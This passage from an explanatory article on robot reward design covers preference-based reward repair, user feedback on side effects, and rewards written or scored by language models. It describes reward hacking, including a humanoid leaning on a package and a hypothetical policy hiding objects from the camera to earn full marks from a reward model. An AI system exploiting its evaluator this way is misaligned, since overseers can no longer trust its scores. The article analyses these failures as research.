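The method still needs a lot of feedback. Assuming 10 seconds per comparison, a round would take an hour for the tomato grid and 17 hours for the pandemic. The pandemic pairs come from only 158 recorded runs, so sorting those runs into a few grades might be quicker. In these tests, software rather than people made the comparisons, using the true reward with some random error. The results got worse when the researchers doubled the noise in the tomato grid, which meant that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

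Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers, comparisons that cover every run either policy might produce, and a correction that fits all of them. The guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. They also give a small example in which the method stops too soon. The robot's new behaviour beats the reference and the baseline already ranks the two correctly, so the method doesn't look for a third, better behaviour. Similarly, a robot that now avoids the vase but scratches the floor could keep scratching it if its runs always look better than the reference runs.

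The correction can also use only what the software can measure. If the robot's inputs don't include the vase, g can at best steer the robot away from the place where the vase stood, and g will be wrong when somebody moves the vase.

### A correction tested on a real arm

Residual Reward Models, from Cao and colleagues, add the same kind of correction but compare short clips of the robot's own behaviour, without using a reference policy. The correction also takes the baseline's value as an input, so it can learn to follow the baseline in some situations and reverse it in others.

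They trained policies in simulation for a Franka Panda arm and then ran them on the real arm without further training. For the two harder tasks, pushing a block and picking it up and carrying it, the baseline rewarded only bringing the gripper close to the block, so the rest of the reward had to come from the feedback. The table compares this method with PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from comparisons.

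| Success on the real arm | Training steps | PEBBLE | Baseline plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pushing | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Picking up and carrying | 600,000 | 0% | 85.0% |
| | 800,000 | 0% | 95.0% |

(Cao and colleagues report 100 attempts behind each figure, but 33.3% is impossible with 100 attempts. All the percentages fit 60.)

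The carrying task gives the clearest result because PEBBLE never succeeded at it. In the other two tasks, the correction mostly saved training time. Software again generated the feedback, answering 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, or about 6,000 by step 600,000, from a known true reward. That reward consisted entirely of distances between the gripper, the block and the goal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback can complete an unfinished goal term on real hardware, but it doesn't test whether feedback can supply a missing safety term.

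In one smaller test with human feedback, five volunteers made 400 comparisons while a simulated arm learned to open a window. The corrected baseline again learned faster than PEBBLE. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a rough guide. Hiding that number would be safer when the purpose is to find omissions, because seeing it could draw people's attention to what the formula already measures.

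In a simulated button-pressing task, raising the share of wrong answers from 10% to 15% cut the corrected baseline's success rate from 98.8% to 46.0%. The success rate of a method without a baseline fell from 16.0% to 2.3%.

Cao and colleagues rescale the baseline so that it typically varies by about 1, and they limit the correction to between −1 and 1 per step. This keeps training stable, but it also means the correction can subtract no more than 1 for the step in which a robot hits somebody. The reward from a few steps of good progress could offset that penalty, so a severe but brief harm probably needs a hand-written penalty or a constraint as well.

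Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that this method often did poorly on their four problems. In the tomato grid, the robot kept heading for the sprinkler, so every comparison was between two trips to the sprinkler, and the software learned to value the tomatoes on the way there. The researchers suspect that the method works on robot arms because the baselines already lead the robot roughly the right way. That can't be the whole explanation, since Cao and colleagues also reached 100% success in simulation with a baseline whose sign they had reversed. Perhaps the arm tasks are easier to explore, so even a badly guided robot sometimes does something worth preferring. Whatever the reason, a designer whose robot makes the same mistake on every run should include runs from another policy in the comparisons.

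### Asking users about side effects

A comparison between two long runs doesn't tell the software which moment made one of them worse. Anand and Saisubramanian have the robot ask about particular situations instead, and vary the kind of answer it asks for. A user might:

- approve or reject an action, with or without saying how serious the side effect is;
- correct the robot as it acts;
- choose the safer of two actions;
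- demonstrate a safe action;
- look at the scene while the robot records where their gaze goes.

The robot first groups situations that have similar features, such as squares with a vase on carpet and squares with a vase on a hard floor. In each round it asks more questions about the groups where the last answers showed the most errors in its predictions. It also chooses a format for the questions. It favours formats that the user is likely to answer, that take little effort and that have been informative so far, but it sometimes tries ones it has rarely used. A classifier then predicts whether each action causes no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and the software subtracts 0, 5 or 10 from the task reward.

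In simulation, this usually reduced side effects at least as much as the other ways of choosing questions, but the robot's trips became longer. In a city where the robot damages grass by crossing it, the average cost of a trip rose from 36 to 49, close to the 51 of a robot that knew the true penalties from the start. In a box-pushing task, it rose from 40 to 46. There the robot could avoid the harm altogether by wrapping the box before pushing it over a hazardous area, which added only 1 to the cost.

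The robot learned fastest from corrections, but someone has to watch it constantly to give them. Corrections can also rule out safe actions. When a user corrects an action, the software marks every other action in that situation as unacceptable, and treats them all as severe mistakes unless the user says how serious the problem was. If a robot could pass safely on either side of a vase and the user steered it left, it would learn that going right is as bad as breaking the vase.

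Anand and Saisubramanian assume that users answer immediately and accurately, and they leave tests with real users to later work. Someone also chose the right features for their classifier in advance. In the vase task, its inputs are whether each square has a vase and whether it has carpet, so the user only has to teach the robot how much a vase matters.

Human feedback can teach a robot a safety constraint instead of a penalty in its reward. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people nudged a real Franka arm in a safer direction as it poured water, and the arm learned the constraint from a few tens of nudges.

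### Harms that nobody notices

All these forms of feedback correct only the harms that somebody sees and recognises as such. If a robot puts a wet plate on a letter and the person watching looks only at the plate, they will approve the run. The software then learns that the run was fine. This can be worse than learning nothing, because Preference-Based Reward Repair is designed to protect the baseline wherever people seem to agree with it.

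Some harms, such as a hot motor or a hard grip, don't show on video, and others, such as a floor that wears through after a year, appear only after the feedback has been given. The person giving feedback may also not be the one affected. For example, someone watching a delivery robot from a desk won't hear the noise that the neighbours hear through their ceiling.

Rare harms are difficult for a different reason, which is that they may not appear in any recorded run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recorded between 19 and 79 runs of the trained policy per round. If the policy breaks something once in 1,000 runs, the chance of recording this at least once is about 2% with 19 runs and 8% with 79. Pairing the runs in every possible way can produce thousands of comparisons, but it doesn't make the accident any more likely to appear.

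The experiments above can't show how serious this problem is, because their simulated judges use the true reward and so never overlook an outcome that counts. A fairer test would have people judge runs in which the researchers had planted an easily missed harm, and report how often the learned correction accounted for it.

### Rewards written by AI models

A language model is trained on text about far more kitchens, accidents and complaints than any one engineer has read about, so it might include reward terms that an expert forgets. It can write competent rewards. In the simulated table-top tasks of Cao and colleagues, a baseline reward written by OpenAI's GPT-5 gave better results than a simple hand-written one, although training was faster with the hand-written one in a walking task. With DrEureka, adding safety instructions to the prompt produced a reward that worked on a real Go1 robot,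 where the earlier reward had failed. But people wrote those instructions, which already listed most of what mattered.

The language model also needs feedback on the behaviour its reward produces. Eureka, the predecessor of DrEureka, trains policies on several rewards, then prompts the language model to improve the reward using statistics such as the success rate and the size of each term. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that very different failures can produce the same statistics. For example, a humanoid that throws a package to its destination and one that pushes it there both count as successes.

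The Reward Design Agent uses video of the robot to revise its rewards. GPT-5 splits a written instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards for them. The system trains a policy on each reward and records the robot, then GPT-5 scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and briefly explains each score. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses its explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward code. The system runs this cycle five times.

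In the package task, the instruction was to walk up to the package, stand behind it, keep in contact and push it to the goal. An early version of the robot leaned on the package with its chest. The model noted that the hands were barely touching the package and changed the reward for moving it forward to

forward reward × the smaller of the two hands' contact scores.

If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0.1 (invented figures), the robot now gets only a tenth of the reward for the same movement, so leaning is no longer worthwhile even though it still moves the package.

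Lee and colleagues graded each finished policy by having GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate how well the robot followed the instruction in five videos. They call the average rating "alignment", which ranges from 0 to 1. Success is the benchmark's own yes-or-no test.

| Reward | Alignment, 12 table-top tasks | Success | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
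| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hand-written by the benchmark's authors | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(For the hand-written humanoid rewards, the text of the paper gives 0.25 and 0.08 instead of the 0.16 and 0.05 in its chart. They did badly either way.)

On the table-top tasks, the two automated systems did about equally well. On the humanoid tasks, the system that watched the robot achieved much better alignment than Eureka but somewhat lower success. In the package task, its robot delivered the package every time from an early round, so a designer who looked only at the success rate would have stopped there, when alignment was only 0.30. Alignment rose to 0.68 over the later rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka, whose robot threw or kicked the package.

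Video analysis caused most of the improvement. When Lee and colleagues added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, video analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the instruction into subtasks raised alignment by only another 0.02, but it raised success from 0.83 to 1.00.

The process takes a lot of computing because each humanoid task needs eight rewards in each of five rounds, or 40 training runs. With one reward per round instead of eight, alignment on the two test tasks fell from 0.84 to 0.46. The system also struggles when one subtask interferes with another. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

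These results don't show that the system finds what experts forget. It compares the robot's behaviour with an instruction, so it can catch a robot that ignores part of the instruction, but it doesn't specifically check for harms that the instruction doesn't mention. All the tasks were in simulation, and neither measure in the table counts damage.

The leaning robot is a partial exception. Lee and colleagues say that it violated the instruction, but the robot stood behind the package, kept in contact and pushed it to the goal. The requirement to use both hands came from the model. Many people would probably have wanted the robot to use both hands, and if so, the model supplied an unstated expectation. But it could just as easily have added a preference that nobody holds, so a designer needs to read the revised subtasks to check which it has done.

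The grading also favours the Reward Design Agent, which selects rewards using a vision model's assessments of the videos. Another vision model from the same company then grades the result. Eureka had no access to such assessments. If the two models make the same mistakes, the alignment score can't reveal them. Human ratings of the same videos would show how much of the advantage is real.

### Rewards scored by AI models

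Other systems train on scores from a model that watches the robot, instead of using hand-written reward code. These learned reward models can help when nobody knows how to write a formula for the task, but their accuracy depends on the task. In a 2026 test, three of them ranked pairs of pick-and-place runs as people did 72 to 77% of the time, but pairs of tool-use runs only 52 to 62% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one run a lid struck a bowl, and the collision was scored as progress.

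That last error is especially worrying for safety, because a lid hitting a bowl looks a lot like a lid being placed on it. In both cases the objects come together, which usually means success, but the speed and force of the contact differ. A reward model trained mostly to recognise progress may therefore be least reliable when damage happens.

Training can make such errors much more common than they were in testing, because it moves the robot towards behaviour that the reward model overrates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model wrongly passes 2% of the failed grasps in a test set of recorded runs, always because the gripper hides the object from the camera. A policy that trains on the model's scores may learn to hide the object every time, since this earns full marks.

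A learned correction can have the same weakness. In the insulin problem, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept training on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair, and the patient's results eventually got worse. In the pandemic and traffic problems, longer training did no harm. They recommend training the final policy for about as long as the policies that people judged. If the designer wants to train for longer, it makes sense to collect fresh comparisons from the new policy.

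The Reward Design Agent is less exposed to errors in the vision model's scores, because its policies never train on those scores. It uses them only to choose among a few dozen rewards, and each policy trains on code that an engineer can read and run through the earlier checks. Choosing the highest score still favours a reward whose policy happens to be scored too highly, but the robot doesn't get millions of attempts to find behaviour that the model scores wrongly.

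A designer can also give the model data besides images. In the package task, GPT-5 received the video and the logged values of the reward terms, and a hand-contact reading of 0.14 helped reveal that the robot was leaning. The log could also include contact forces, motor temperatures or the object health scores from OopsieVerse.
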